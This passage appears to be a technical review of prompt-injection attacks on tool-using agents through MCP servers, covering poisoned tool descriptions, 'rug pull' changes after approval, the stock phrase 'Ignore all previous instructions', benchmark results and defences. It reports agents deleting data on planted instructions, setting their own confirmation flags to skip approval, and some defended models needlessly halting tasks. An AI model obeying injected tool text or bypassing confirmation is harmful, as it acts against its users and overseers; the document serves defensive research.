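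5. The server runs the tool and returns text, images, audio, links or a JSON value. It can also reply that it first needs more information from the user.
6. The operator may change the tools at any later time. The server should then notify clients that have subscribed to such notices, and they fetch the list again.

A definition from step 2 might look like this:

```
{"name": "get_invoice",
 "description": "Fetch the invoice for a given month.",
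 "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
                 "properties": {"month": {"type": "string",

"description": "Year and month, as 2026-12"}},
                 "required": ["month"]},
 "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": true}}
```

The server's operator can write free text in two places, the tool's description and the description of each argument. The annotations are optional hints about the tool's behaviour, such as whether the tool can destroy data or only read it.

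### How a server differs from a document

A model reads a poisoned email only if a task leads the agent to open it, but it reads a poisoned tool description in step 3, before it sees any of the task's data, and again in every later task while the server stays connected. The attack can work even if the agent never calls the attacker's tool. Trail of Bits, a security company, calls this "line jumping" because the attack takes effect before any safeguard that depends on approving a call.

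Tool descriptions are also meant to guide the agent. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in emails, since an agent can usually do its work without following them. But "write the month as 2026-12" and "call `list_accounts` first" are ordinary lines in a tool definition, and an agent that ignored them would use the tool wrongly. The format doesn't mark which instructions concern the proper use of the tool, so the model has to work that out.

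The agent receives the tool definitions from every connected server in the same input, so text from one server can change how it uses another server's tools. For example, an invoice server's tool description could contain a rule about payments, and the agent might apply that rule when it calls a bank server's payment tool. The bank's server, which the user has good reason to trust, would then send the money.

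### What the specification requires

The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol overview extends this to descriptions of tool behaviour in general, and adds that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. The rule is easier to apply to annotations than to descriptions, because a client can ignore an untrusted read-only hint, but if it withholds the description, the model may not know how to use the tool.

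According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, an operator can annotate a tool as read-only and still have it delete files, and no annotation makes a model resist injected instructions. The post says most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed, so they handle one found on the internet much like a company's own. For anything that needs a guarantee, it recommends network controls or sandboxing (running software where it can reach only permitted files and addresses). It also warns that a tool's risk depends on which other tools are in the session.

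The revision of 28 July 2026 mostly changed how clients and servers communicate. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it removed the opening handshake and sessions, so every request now carries its own version number and client details. A server must state how long a client may keep a tool list before fetching it again, and should return the tools in a fixed order. The list may still change over time but must not differ from one connection to the next. Several other changes tighten authorisation; for example, a client may no longer reuse credentials with a different authorisation server.

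None of the listed changes requires a client to store an approved definition, check a signature on it or ask the user to approve it again when it changes. The storage period is only a hint about freshness, and the server may return a different description after that period ends. The fixed order makes two copies of a list easier to compare, although its stated purpose is caching.

The end of sessions may also make malicious descriptions harder to recognise. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier from one tool, and the model passes it to the next. More harmless tools will therefore depend on an earlier call to another tool, and their descriptions may say so. In one type of attack that researchers test, the malicious description also states a prerequisite, but an invented one.

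### How often poisoned descriptions work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) builds its test cases from 353 tools on 45 real servers. In each of 1,348 cases, the model receives a server's genuine tool definitions, one poisoned definition and a harmless request. The attack succeeds if the model proposes a call to a genuine tool that would do what the attacker wanted. The benchmark scores only the proposed call, not any damage that would follow.

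Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for o1-mini. The most successful type of attack, with an ASR of 46.7%, changed an argument in a call that the user wanted. With the invoice tool, such an attack could change the account to be paid. Models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Reasoning before answering made models more vulnerable, raising the ASR of Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8% and those of three larger Qwen3 models by 22 to 35 percentage points. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

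Attacks can also transfer poorly between channels. In a small experiment in the same study, Wang and colleagues moved InjecAgent's attack instructions from tool outputs into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B, the ASR was 0.1% with reasoning and zero without it. They suggest that an instruction in a tool result is prominent because the model has just read it, while the same instruction in a description is one of many and doesn't specify when to act on it. MCPTox's own attacks tie the instruction to a kind of task. The comparison covers only one model and does not test the explanation separately. Still, a developer who tested a defence by pasting InjecAgent's attacks into descriptions might measure a near-zero ASR even with the defence turned off.

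Putting "Ignore all previous instructions" before the planted text raised the average attack success rate (ASR) by only 2.6 points. Since attackers gain little from such phrases, a detector that looks for them, as Prompt Guard 2 does, may have little to detect in these descriptions.

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) runs whole tasks on real servers for browsing, finance, maps, code repositories and web search, whereas MCPTox stops at the first proposed call. The benchmark has 245 cases, each pairing a task with one of 20 kinds of attack, and about three quarters of the attacks come from the server. Separate programs check whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attack did. In one case, the user asks about holdings in Johnson & Johnson, but a poisoned tool definition replaces the company's stock symbol with Tesla's, so the agent plans the right steps but carries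 them out for Tesla.

All 13 models that Zong and colleagues tested were vulnerable, and the more resistant ones tended to complete fewer tasks. The attacks that succeeded most often targeted the host's processing, for instance by altering the user's request on its way to the model. These attacks are less relevant to a new connector because they require control of the application, not just a server.

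MCP Security Bench also runs real tools. Its 2,000 cases cover 12 types of attack and 405 tools. Among the nine models tested, the more capable ones were again more vulnerable.

These benchmarks mainly show how models behave. None was designed to test a defence on servers that were not used to develop it, and such tests are hard to find in the published work on MCP.

### When a definition changes after approval

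In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that approving a tool once does not protect a user if the tool's description later changes. It connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and to a second server, controlled by the attacker, that at first offered a harmless tool. After the user approved that tool, the second server replaced its description with one that changed how the agent used WhatsApp. The agent then sent the user's messages to the attacker, even though nothing was wrong with the WhatsApp server. Researchers call a harmful change after approval a "rug pull".

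Pinning is a direct answer to this attack. When the user first approves a tool, the client stores its definition or a short fingerprint computed from it. At each later listing, the client applies a simple rule:

```
if fingerprint(current definition) = fingerprint(approved definition):  keep the tool
otherwise:                                                              ask the user again
```

Trail of Bits offers pinning of tool definitions in its tool mcp-context-protector, together with checks on the descriptions themselves. Pinning uses no training examples, so it works as well on a new connector as on an old one. But it protects only against changes, so it would have stopped none of the poisoned descriptions in MCPTox, which were all malicious from the start. It also misses changes to the server's code that don't change the definition, and it interrupts the user whenever a harmless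 update does change it.

Scanners search tool definitions for suspicious commands before the model reads them, and are meant to catch descriptions that are malicious from the start. Wang and colleagues suggest this defence and name Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan as an example, but they did not measure how well it works. Scanners have the same difficulty as the model, because genuine definitions also contain commands. A scanner that flags every "call this first" will block legitimate servers, but one that allows them all will miss invented prerequisites.

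Another approach places a wrapper, or gateway, between client and server to inspect each message. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, describes one that intercepts tool calls, scans responses and detects changes to schemas. A gateway receives everything a server sends, so it can check every channel. However, its response scanning may transfer to new tools as unevenly as the detectors Liu tested. Detecting schema changes should work with any server because it only requires a comparison.

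### Trying a server out first

Reading a definition can't reveal whether the tool does what its description promises. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, therefore have the agent try the server out before trusting it. Their defence works in three stages:

- **Before use**, a language model invents calls that fit each tool's definition and contain no real user data. It then judges whether each response matches the description. The agent rejects the server if the share of failed checks passes a threshold.
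- **During a call**, a guard confines the server to permitted files and network addresses and records what it does there.
- **After a number of calls**, the model compares recent behaviour with earlier behaviour and rejects a server that has drifted.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 76 malicious servers and six models. Agents withstood about 10% of the attacks on average without the defence and about 95% with it. The trial calls alone caught between 2% and 55% of rug pulls, depending on the model. The two later stages raised this to 79–98%, which supports continuing to check a server after approving it.

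MCPShield rejected 2% of harmless servers when it ran on GPT-4o-mini, 19% on DeepSeek V3.2 and 29% on Qwen3-235B. An operator using Qwen would lose more than a quarter of the harmless servers, though Zhou and colleagues see no over-refusal in these figures. The rates mostly move in steps of about 5.9 points, which implies a sample of about 17 harmless servers. The trial calls used roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens as the servers' normal use.

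The trial calls carry a marker that identifies them as tests. An attacker could write a server that behaves harmlessly whenever it detects the marker, so the later stages would have to catch it. Without the marker, though, a trial call to a legitimate payment tool might move real money.

The guard works only where the user can watch the server run, normally on the user's own machine. An accounting firm would probably host its server itself, and the agent would then have to rely on trial calls and the server's responses.

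Many of the attacks came from other teams' collections, so the test covers more than Zhou and colleagues' own idea of a malicious server. However, they do not say that they held out the 76 servers while choosing the prompts and thresholds, so the 95% may be too high for an unfamiliar server.

### Checking the plan before acting

*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) leaves the server alone and checks what the agent intends to do. A language model first derives limits from the user's request alone. For a travel booking, one limit might be that payments go only to merchants, never to private individuals. The system then rewrites tool descriptions and results as neutral statements, dropping any commands. The agent proposes several courses of action without carrying any out. A verifier, also a language model, approves an action only if it stays within the limits and the request requires it.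 If the verifier rejects a course, the agent tries another.

Lin and colleagues tested VIGIL on their own benchmark, SIREN, which extends AgentDojo's simulated accounts to 496 tools. In 959 cases, the attacker is a tool provider who puts the attack in a tool description (537 cases) or in a result or error message (422 cases). In another 949 cases, taken from AgentDojo, the attack is in ordinary data such as emails. The table gives ASR for Qwen3-max. The first two columns combine the published rates for individual attack types.

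| Defence | Attacks in descriptions | Attacks in results and errors | Attacks in AgentDojo data | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 72.5% | 38.9% | 79.6% |
| Spotlighting | 67.0% | 59.2% | 39.8% | 77.6% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 71.3% | 16.6% | 8.1% | 43.9% |
| MELON | 61.8% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 71.4% |
| DRIFT | 51.4% | 8.8% | 14.1% | 76.5% |
| CaMeL | 29.8% | 19.7% | 0.0% | 46.8% |
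| Tool Filter | 23.6% | 15.6% | 0.1% | 45.9% |
| VIGIL | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 74.5% |

MELON repeats part of the agent's run with the user's request masked and looks for suspicious tool calls, while DRIFT updates its security rules as the task goes on. Without a defence, attacks in tool descriptions succeeded about as often as attacks in results and errors, but every defence let through more of the attacks in descriptions. The classifier cut the success rate of attacks in results and errors from 72.5% to 16.6% and barely affected attacks in descriptions. If it screened only tool outputs, as such detectors usually do, it never checked the descriptions, and the result reflects a gap in coverage more than a failure to recognise the attack.

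CaMeL stopped every attack in AgentDojo's data but let through 30% of those in tool descriptions. Its guarantee about untrusted data doesn't cover attacks that arrive in the tool definitions. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to CaMeL's planning stage, where a poisoned definition can influence the plan.

VIGIL is weakest against descriptions that advertise a malicious tool as an improved version of a genuine one. These attacks succeeded 24% of the time on Qwen3-max and 38% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a description may contain no command to strip out, and the tool appears to fit the request, so neither check has much to reject.

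Removing the rewriting step raised the attack success rate for all malicious-tool attacks from 8.1% to 24.2%, and removing the verifier raised it to 45.1%. Rewriting descriptions seems to help, but checking the action provides most of the protection.

VIGIL's utility results are weaker. When a malicious tool was present, the Qwen agent with VIGIL both resisted the attack and finished the user's task in only 27.5% of cases, although no other defence did better. With Gemini and no attack, VIGIL reduced utility from 65.3% to 40.8%. VIGIL also stores courses of action it has approved, which makes repeated tasks more efficient, but it has no stored approvals for a newly connected server.

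The same team designed VIGIL and the benchmark, so the results show how VIGIL handles the kinds of malicious tool that team had in mind. The tools and attacks are simulated, so results on real servers could differ.

### Who confirms a destructive call

If an attack gets past these defences, a person may still be able to stop the resulting tool call. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but leaves open whether the host or the server must request approval. The host can show a prompt before it forwards the call, or the server can send a question for the host to pass on to the user, a mechanism known in MCP as elicitation.

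For *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of MCP servers and of the software that connects to them. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry and looked for destructive tools, meaning those that delete data, send messages, move money or run commands. They estimate that 90% of these tools (95% interval 82–95%) have no confirmation on the server's side. Thirty-two of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits do not ask for approval by default.

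They then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 hosts that are finished applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would go through without approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, judged from their documentation, lowered this to 47.5%. Both figures are shares of possible pairs under default settings and do not measure how often destructive calls run without approval in real use.

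Some existing confirmation steps are weak. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default request the user's confirmation before a destructive action. If the host cannot relay the request, 30 of them proceed anyway and another 100 accept a confirmation flag that the model can set itself.

In live tests, Yao and colleagues gave agents a list of notes containing a planted instruction to delete another note. Five low-cost models carried out the deletion in 479 of 1,200 runs, though one model never did. One server required a confirmation flag. When the planted text didn't mention the flag, models still set it and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts.

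The table shows how three changes to the defaults would affect the 25 applications. The last column covers harmless tools that the study's software classified as destructive.

| Default | Destructive, no approval | Destructive, server refuses | Harmless, user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays the server's questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless annotations mark the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
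| Every destructive tool refuses without a human answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Having the host prompt users would close most of the gap, but users would also get many more questions about harmless tools. People who see that many prompts may start approving them without reading, and the study does not measure whether anyone reads them.

The 5.4% also depends on Yao and colleagues' assumption that the server provides honest annotations. An attacker who runs a server can mark a destructive tool as read-only and avoid the confirmation prompt. Asking the user to confirm every call, regardless of annotations, would close that loophole but add still more prompts. Even then, a poisoned description can make the agent call a trusted tool with the wrong arguments. The prompt for the December bill would show the attacker's account number, and the user would have to notice that it was not Northside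 Energy's.

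## Training models to ignore instructions in data

A confirmation prompt appears only after the model has followed the planted instruction. Developers can also train the model to ignore such instructions, which requires no separate detector and adds no computation after training.

### From StruQ to SecAlign

*StruQ* (2024) introduced separate fields for instructions and data. Fine-tuning on examples with an instruction planted in the data field then makes the model more likely to give an answer that ignores the planted instruction.

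This training never shows the model which answer to avoid. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) suggest that this is why more than half of attacks still succeeded against StruQ when an algorithm had optimised the planted text. A language model has many possible answers, so training can make the right one more likely without making the attacker's much less likely.

SecAlign trains models on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to reject. It brought the success rate of optimised attacks below 10% in most tests, although its training data contained only two simple kinds of attack.

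### One training pair

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, kept the pairs but changed how they are built. They added an "input" role to the model's chat format, alongside the system and user roles, and the agent's software has to put all outside text there. One of their examples works like this:

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Trusted request (user role) | "Given a dish name, provide a recipe." |
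| Untrusted data (input role) | "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" |
| Preferred response | A recipe for an omelette |
| Rejected response | An answer about yoga |

The undefended model generates both responses before training starts. It generates the recipe from the request and the word "Omelette", and the yoga answer from the planted question alone.

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

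```
margin = log( P_new(recipe) / P_old(recipe) )
       - log( P_new(yoga answer) / P_old(yoga answer) )

loss   = -log( sigmoid( β × margin ) )
```

All four probabilities are calculated given the full input, including the planted question. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the margin affects the loss. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the recipe and halves that of the yoga answer, the margin rises to log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.626 when β is 0.1.

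SecAlign's training examples mostly put the planted instruction at the end of the data, and models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. Li, Yu and colleagues found the same shortcut when they put two exam questions in one prompt. At the start of an AgentDojo task, the last instruction is the user's own request, so this shortcut can make the model ignore the user. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with planted instructions at the end completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks and sometimes returned an empty answer. When Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the start of the data, the model completed 84.5%, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. The attack success rate was 0% before this change and 1.9% after it.

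The attack success rate on InjecAgent was 28.5% when the model was trained on responses written by GPT-5, compared with 0.5% when it was trained on its own. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the model partly learning GPT-5's style.

### Why this might work with new tools

Meta-SecAlign's training data contains no tools. Its defence should transfer to new tools if the model learns what the input role means rather than what attacks look like, and the first results fit this hypothesis. Training a Llama model on text alone cut its attack success rate from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent.

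These results may also have a less useful explanation, which is that the model learned to ignore anything off-topic. The instructions planted in the training data come from randomly chosen examples, so they usually have nothing to do with the user's request. AgentDojo's attackers also pursue goals separate from that request. Testing on-topic attacks, such as a supplier's note that changes the account number for the December bill, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

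The input role also covers only part of what a connector supplies. Tool definitions usually go in the system prompt, which the model learns to trust, so this training gives no reason to expect protection against a poisoned tool description.

Four later studies changed the training method, the training data or both. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, again trained on text tasks only. *ToolHazard* and *RAISED* describe training on tools that language models generated. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained an attacking model alongside the defending one. The studies differ in what was new to the model at test time:

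| Method and test | Model | Unseen in training | Shared with training | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign, AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | Tools, tasks, benchmark | The input role | 14.7% → 1.9% |
| SecOPD, AgentDojo | Qwen3.6-27B | Tools, tasks, benchmark | The input role | 26.7% → 4.7% |
| ToolHazard, withheld attacks | Qwen3-8B | Three attack templates, nearly all environments | The generator of tools and tasks | 37.2% → 26.9% |
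| ToolHazard, AgentDojo | Qwen3-8B | Tools, tasks, benchmark | A similar attack template | 29.2% → 18.3% |
| RAISED, AgentDojo | Gemma 4 12B | Tools, tasks, benchmark | General patterns of task | 39.5% → 1.0% |
| CoER, main test | Qwen3.5-9B | Exact combinations of task and attack | Tools, domains, family of attackers | 41.3% → 0.2% |
| CoER, AgentLAB | Qwen3.5-9B | Attack goals, attacking model | Some environments | 37.4% → 14.1% |
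| CoER, InjecAgent | Qwen3.5-9B | Whole benchmark, including its attacks | Nothing from the benchmark | 7.5% → 0.0% |

The rows don't rank the methods, because the models and attacks differ.

### Text-only training, tested on tools

SecOPD addresses a weakness of preference pairs. A model may write the omelette recipe and then add a paragraph about yoga. DPO judges whole responses, so it can't mark the first part as right and the second as wrong. In SecOPD, the model in training answers the attacked input, and a frozen copy of the original scores each token of that answer after reading the clean input:

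```
feedback on a token = log P_original( token | clean input )
                    - log P_trained( token | attacked input )
```

The frozen copy does not receive the planted question, so it gives the yoga tokens a low probability. Training therefore suppresses those tokens, while the recipe tokens keep a high probability.

Peng and colleagues compared SecOPD with Meta-SecAlign and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that gives each whole response a single reward. All three used text tasks from the same public dataset. The results below are for AgentDojo.

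| Training | ASR | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 92.8% | 74.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5.5% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| GRPO | 0.7% | 82.5% | 79.2% |
| SecOPD | 4.7% | 90.7% | 79.8% |

Resistance learned from text clearly carried over to tools, but SecOPD's lead over Meta-SecAlign is too small to mean much. Of 949 attacks, 45 succeeded against SecOPD and 52 against Meta-SecAlign, and SecOPD's task completion rate under attack was 11 percentage points lower. SecOPD was weakest on Slack, where 24.8% of attacks succeeded and it completed 50.5% of tasks under attack, compared with 72.4% for the undefended model.

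The evaluation added a prompt sandwich to every model, so these figures measure the two defences together. The attack was also a fixed template.

### Training on generated tools

If text-only training already transfers, the benefit of including tools in the training data is less clear. ToolHazard uses a language model to write simulated applications, such as a hotel booking system, each with working tools and stored data. It first trains the agent on successful runs without attacks. It then adds attacks during reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing the user's task and penalises it for carrying out the attacker's.

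The developers kept the test tools, as well as the test attacks, out of training. They trained on 60 environments and tested on 28 others, which contain 512 tools. The two lists share one name, that of an e-commerce product review system. The same pipeline generated both sets from the same two collections of example tasks, so the test tools are new but probably similar in style to the training tools.

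In the withheld-attack test, the model trained on three of six attack templates and was tested on the other three. Its ASR fell from 37.19% to 26.92%. However, a model trained only in environments without attacks reached 28.75%, so attack training accounts for about 1.8 points of the 10.3-point drop. Training on all six templates lowered the ASR only slightly further, to 25.45%, so unfamiliar wording was not the main obstacle.

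On AgentDojo, attack training made a bigger difference. Clean training lowered the ASR from 29.16% to 27.08%, and full training, with all six templates, lowered it to 18.34%. One of those templates imitates an important message from the user about something to do first, as does AgentDojo's usual attack. The tools in this test were new, but the attack may have resembled one used in training.

Clean training does not always help, either. On ToolHazard's own benchmark, it raised the attack success rate against the smaller Qwen3-4B from 25.05% to 32.41%, while the model's task completion under attack rose from about 38% to 69%. Debenedetti and colleagues saw a similar link between capability and vulnerability.

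RAISED provides a better-controlled comparison. The model being defended, Gemma 4 12B, writes small environments with three to six tools each, solves tasks in them, and then writes injections for some of the tool outputs. Self-distillation then trains a copy of the model to reproduce the original's token-by-token predictions from the run without injections, whether or not the injections are present. In the table, SecAlign++ is RAISED's name for the Meta-SecAlign recipe, and Glaive is a public set of tool-calling conversations.

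| Method | Training data | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDojo utility, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.5% | 84.5% |
| SecAlign++ | Text only | 1.1% | 77.3% |
| DPO | Glaive | 1.8% | 79.1% |
| Self-distillation | Glaive | 1.1% | 80.1% |
| DPO | Generated by the model | 1.0% | 82.2% |
| Self-distillation (RAISED) | Generated by the model | 1.0% | 83.5% |

Every trained version has an attack success rate between 1% and 2%, whether or not its training data includes tools. This is good evidence for the transfer hypothesis on security, at least for this model and a fixed attack. The tool data does improve utility.

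The result was less clear on a second model, Nemotron 3 Nano, where attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 4.0% of the time after SecAlign++ training and 0.5% after RAISED training. Doubling SecAlign++'s training steps lowered its attack success rate to 0.7%, but the share of problems the model solved on MBPP, a programming test, fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. The main comparison used about 5,000 training examples for SecAlign++ and 10,000 for RAISED, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference on Nemotron.

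### When the tool's instructions are legitimate

Training against injection can also make a model ignore harmless guidance, such as a supplier's request to quote a customer number. *RAISED* documents such failures. In one task, the user asks the agent to change a password, and a tool reports that it has emailed a verification code. The undefended model reads the code from the inbox and completes the task. A defended model stops and asks the user for the code, although the user had told it to finish without further help.

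Undefended Gemma completed seven such tasks. The SecAlign++ version completed three of them, a version fine-tuned on fixed target answers completed none, and RAISED completed all seven. The developers picked or designed these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the results don't show how common it is.

RAISED's generated tasks include such cases, for example a tool error that names the correct record to use. Some of this harmless guidance is worded like an injection, so the model can't rely on tone alone. Without these patterns in the generation prompts, AgentDojo utility fell from 83.5% to 80.8%, close to the 80.1% with Glaive data. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the choice of tasks rather than from having the model generate its own data.

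Stronger models may lose less utility from this training. Meta-SecAlign did not reduce the utility of Peng and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on attack-free AgentDojo tasks, and SecAlign++ did not reduce the utility of the Qwen3.8-27B model tested with RAISED.

A prompt may also be enough for such a model when the attack is fixed. Spotlighting, a prompting defence, lowered Qwen3.8-27B's attack success rate (ASR) from 5.8% to 0.9%, the same rate as with RAISED. On Gemma, the ASR was 43.9% with spotlighting and 39.5% with no defence.

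### Attackers who adapt

Fixed attacks can hide large differences between trained models. Peng and colleagues also used PISmith, which trains a separate attacking model against each defence. They ran it on SEP, a benchmark of text tasks, and counted an attack as successful if any of ten attempts worked. PISmith succeeded on 97.9% of examples against the undefended model, 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign, 61.2% against GRPO and 9.0% against SecOPD.

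Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD scored almost the same on AgentDojo, but the gap here is 85 points. These results don't show how SecOPD would perform against an adaptive attacker who writes to a tool's output, because the adaptive test contained no tools. The RAISED paper also reports tests with PISmith, but for most combinations of model and defence the attacker never received a reward to learn from. The paper rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

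CoER trains a defender against an attacker that adapts to it. Both models start from Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker can plant text at several points in a task and receives the defender's response before generating its next attempt. Each model also trains against older versions of the other, which helps the defender keep resisting earlier attacks. In a final stage, the defender is trained to imitate 5,760 runs, most of them under attack, in which two stronger models completed the task safely.

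Zhang and colleagues tested CoER on new combinations of task and attack in the seven AgentDojo and AgentDyn domains used for training. An adaptive attacker's success rate fell from 41.3% to 0.2%, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. The attacker also came from CoER's training, and the same group of attackers had helped produce the runs for the final stage. These results therefore don't measure how well the defence transfers to new tools or unfamiliar attackers.

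The effect of the final stage on different tests shows how much that matters:

| Test | Untrained | Before the final stage | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven training domains, CoER's attacker | 41.3% | 25.8% | 0.2% |
| AgentLAB, attacks by GPT-5.4 | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 7.5% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| InjecAgent, with an added override phrase | 22.7% | 17.4% | 2.0% |

On AgentLAB, where GPT-5.4 could rewrite each failed attack once, CoER's final stage barely changed the attack success rate but raised safe completion from 70.4% to 77.1%. CoER did far better on InjecAgent, even though InjecAgent shares no environments with the training data and AgentLAB shares some. A new adaptive attacker therefore seems to have been a bigger problem for CoER than new tools. The comparison is rough because InjecAgent covers only short episodes and Zhang and colleagues did not measure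 utility on it.

Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. Against CoER in the training domains, a single attempt succeeded in 3 of 1,187 cases, or 0.25%. When four versions of the attacker had two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded in 59 cases, or 4.97%.

### Comparing companies' published figures

Companies that develop frontier models publish their own prompt injection results, often in a model's system card, the safety document released with it. A card may give separate rates for tool use, coding, browsing and computer use, where the agent operates a desktop through screenshots. Rates from two companies are comparable only if their tests match in several respects.

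The wording of an attack can change which model ranks as more resistant. In ToolHazard's tests, GPT-5's ASR ranged from 1.2% to 59.1% over the six templates, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 3.5% to 63.2%. Gemini had the lower ASR when the attack spelled out the tool call to make (32.6%, against 59.1% for GPT-5), but the higher one when the attack was presented as a rule that the task had to satisfy (63.2%, against 45.0% for GPT-5). A model's average ASR would therefore depend on which templates a company included.

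The number of attempts and the attacker's ability to adapt matter just as much. CoER rose from 0.25% to 4.97% with more attempts. On SEP, Meta-SecAlign let through 28.9% of examples when six fixed attacks were each tried, and 94.0% under the adaptive attack PISmith.

Results also depend on whether other safeguards are switched on. Screening Gemma's tool outputs with Prompt Guard 2 reduced its attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 16.1% without any change to the model, but it also reduced utility under attack from 64.0% to 42.9%. One company might accurately report the rate for the model alone, and another the rate for the finished product.

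Tests also define a successful attack differently. On WASP, a web-browsing benchmark, the undefended Llama model began to follow the attacker's instructions in 20.2% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 2.4%. ToolHazard gives partial credit for partly completed attacks, whereas AgentDojo counts only completed ones.

Even matching tests from two companies would be weak evidence of how well a defence works on a new connector if one company had trained its model on the tools in the test. Readers could treat a card's tool-use rate as evidence of transfer only if the card listed the tools, attack templates and benchmarks in the training data.

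## Defences that use the tool's schema

A detector or a trained model works with a new tool only if what it learned from other tools still applies. A schema-aware defence also reads the new tool's own definition and sets limits based on the types, arguments or effects declared there. For example, the definition of `get_invoice` might declare that the result contains an amount and a due date.

Developers use a tool's schema to restrict what the tool may return, check the arguments of a call before it runs, and set permissions for each tool.

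### Restricting results to simple types

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, split the agent into a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but cannot act, and a privileged model, which acts without ever reading that text. The quarantined model can pass on only integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list predefined by the developer, because none of these can contain an injected instruction. It can pass on several values at once, but the developer caps the length of any list because a long enough series of numbers could encode text.

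Applied to the invoice tool, the restriction works out differently for each field:

| Field | Permitted form | Can carry an instruction | Can carry a false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `amount` | A number | No | Yes, such as 1,842.00 |
| `due_date` | A date in a fixed format | No | Yes, such as a date that makes the bill look overdue |
| `payee` | One of the user's saved payees | No | Yes, such as a different saved payee |
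| `note` | Free text | Yes | Yes, such as the wrong customer number |

JSON has no date type, so `due_date` arrives as a string and a program has to check its format. If the user has no saved payees, `payee` is free text too.

The note fits none of the simple types. A developer could store it in an "opaque variable", which the privileged model can pass on but not read, and have the agent copy it into the payment reference. The developer could also add an integer field for the customer number, which the quarantined model would fill with 20731. Both solutions require the developer to foresee what suppliers write in notes.

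Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way and compared them with ordinary versions:

| Agent | What the privileged model receives | Utility without attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores for each product review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Meeting scheduling | Proposed time slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | A file number and line numbers | 49.7% → 14.6% | 94.3% → 0% |

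The shopping and scheduling agents lost no performance, because they need only a few values from the untrusted text. A bug report is mostly explanation, which the type restriction keeps from the agent that writes the fix. The restriction may not account for the whole drop in the bug fixer's score, because Jacob and colleagues seem to have tested the defended agent on reports that also contained the injection.

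The tests that recorded no successful attacks counted only injected commands, not false values. In the bug-fixing test, an attack succeeded only if the agent created a particular new file, so misleading the quarantined model into naming the wrong lines would not have counted. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their claims, and give the example of someone misleading a trading agent by posting negative comments about a stock.

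The protection against commands should hold for any new tool, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But a developer has to choose the fields for each application, and Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to find a set that preserves utility.

### Parsing results into expected fields

In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) have a language model choose which fields to keep from a tool's result. Before each tool call, the model states what data it expects, in what format, and within what limits. For a bill, it might expect a positive amount, a date and a company name. When the result arrives, the model extracts only those items, and the agent never receives the rest. The defence can be used on a new connector immediately, because no developer has to choose the fields and the tool doesn't have to declare an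 output format.

Some tasks need a long piece of free text, such as an email to summarise. For these, a second check tests whether the model responds to the text with a tool call. If it does, either the model removes the passage that triggered the call or the agent gets an error.

On AgentDojo's strongest attack template, the two steps together gave these results:

| Model | ASR | Utility without attack |
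|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% → 0.5% | 62% → 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% → 0% | 49% → 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% → 0.1% | 84% → 45% |

Parsing alone was less protective, leaving gpt-oss-120b with an ASR of 4.5% on this attack. The check on free text caused much of the lost utility on Qwen, because the model often misclassified ordinary data as a trigger and deleted it. With parsing alone, Qwen completed 64% of tasks.

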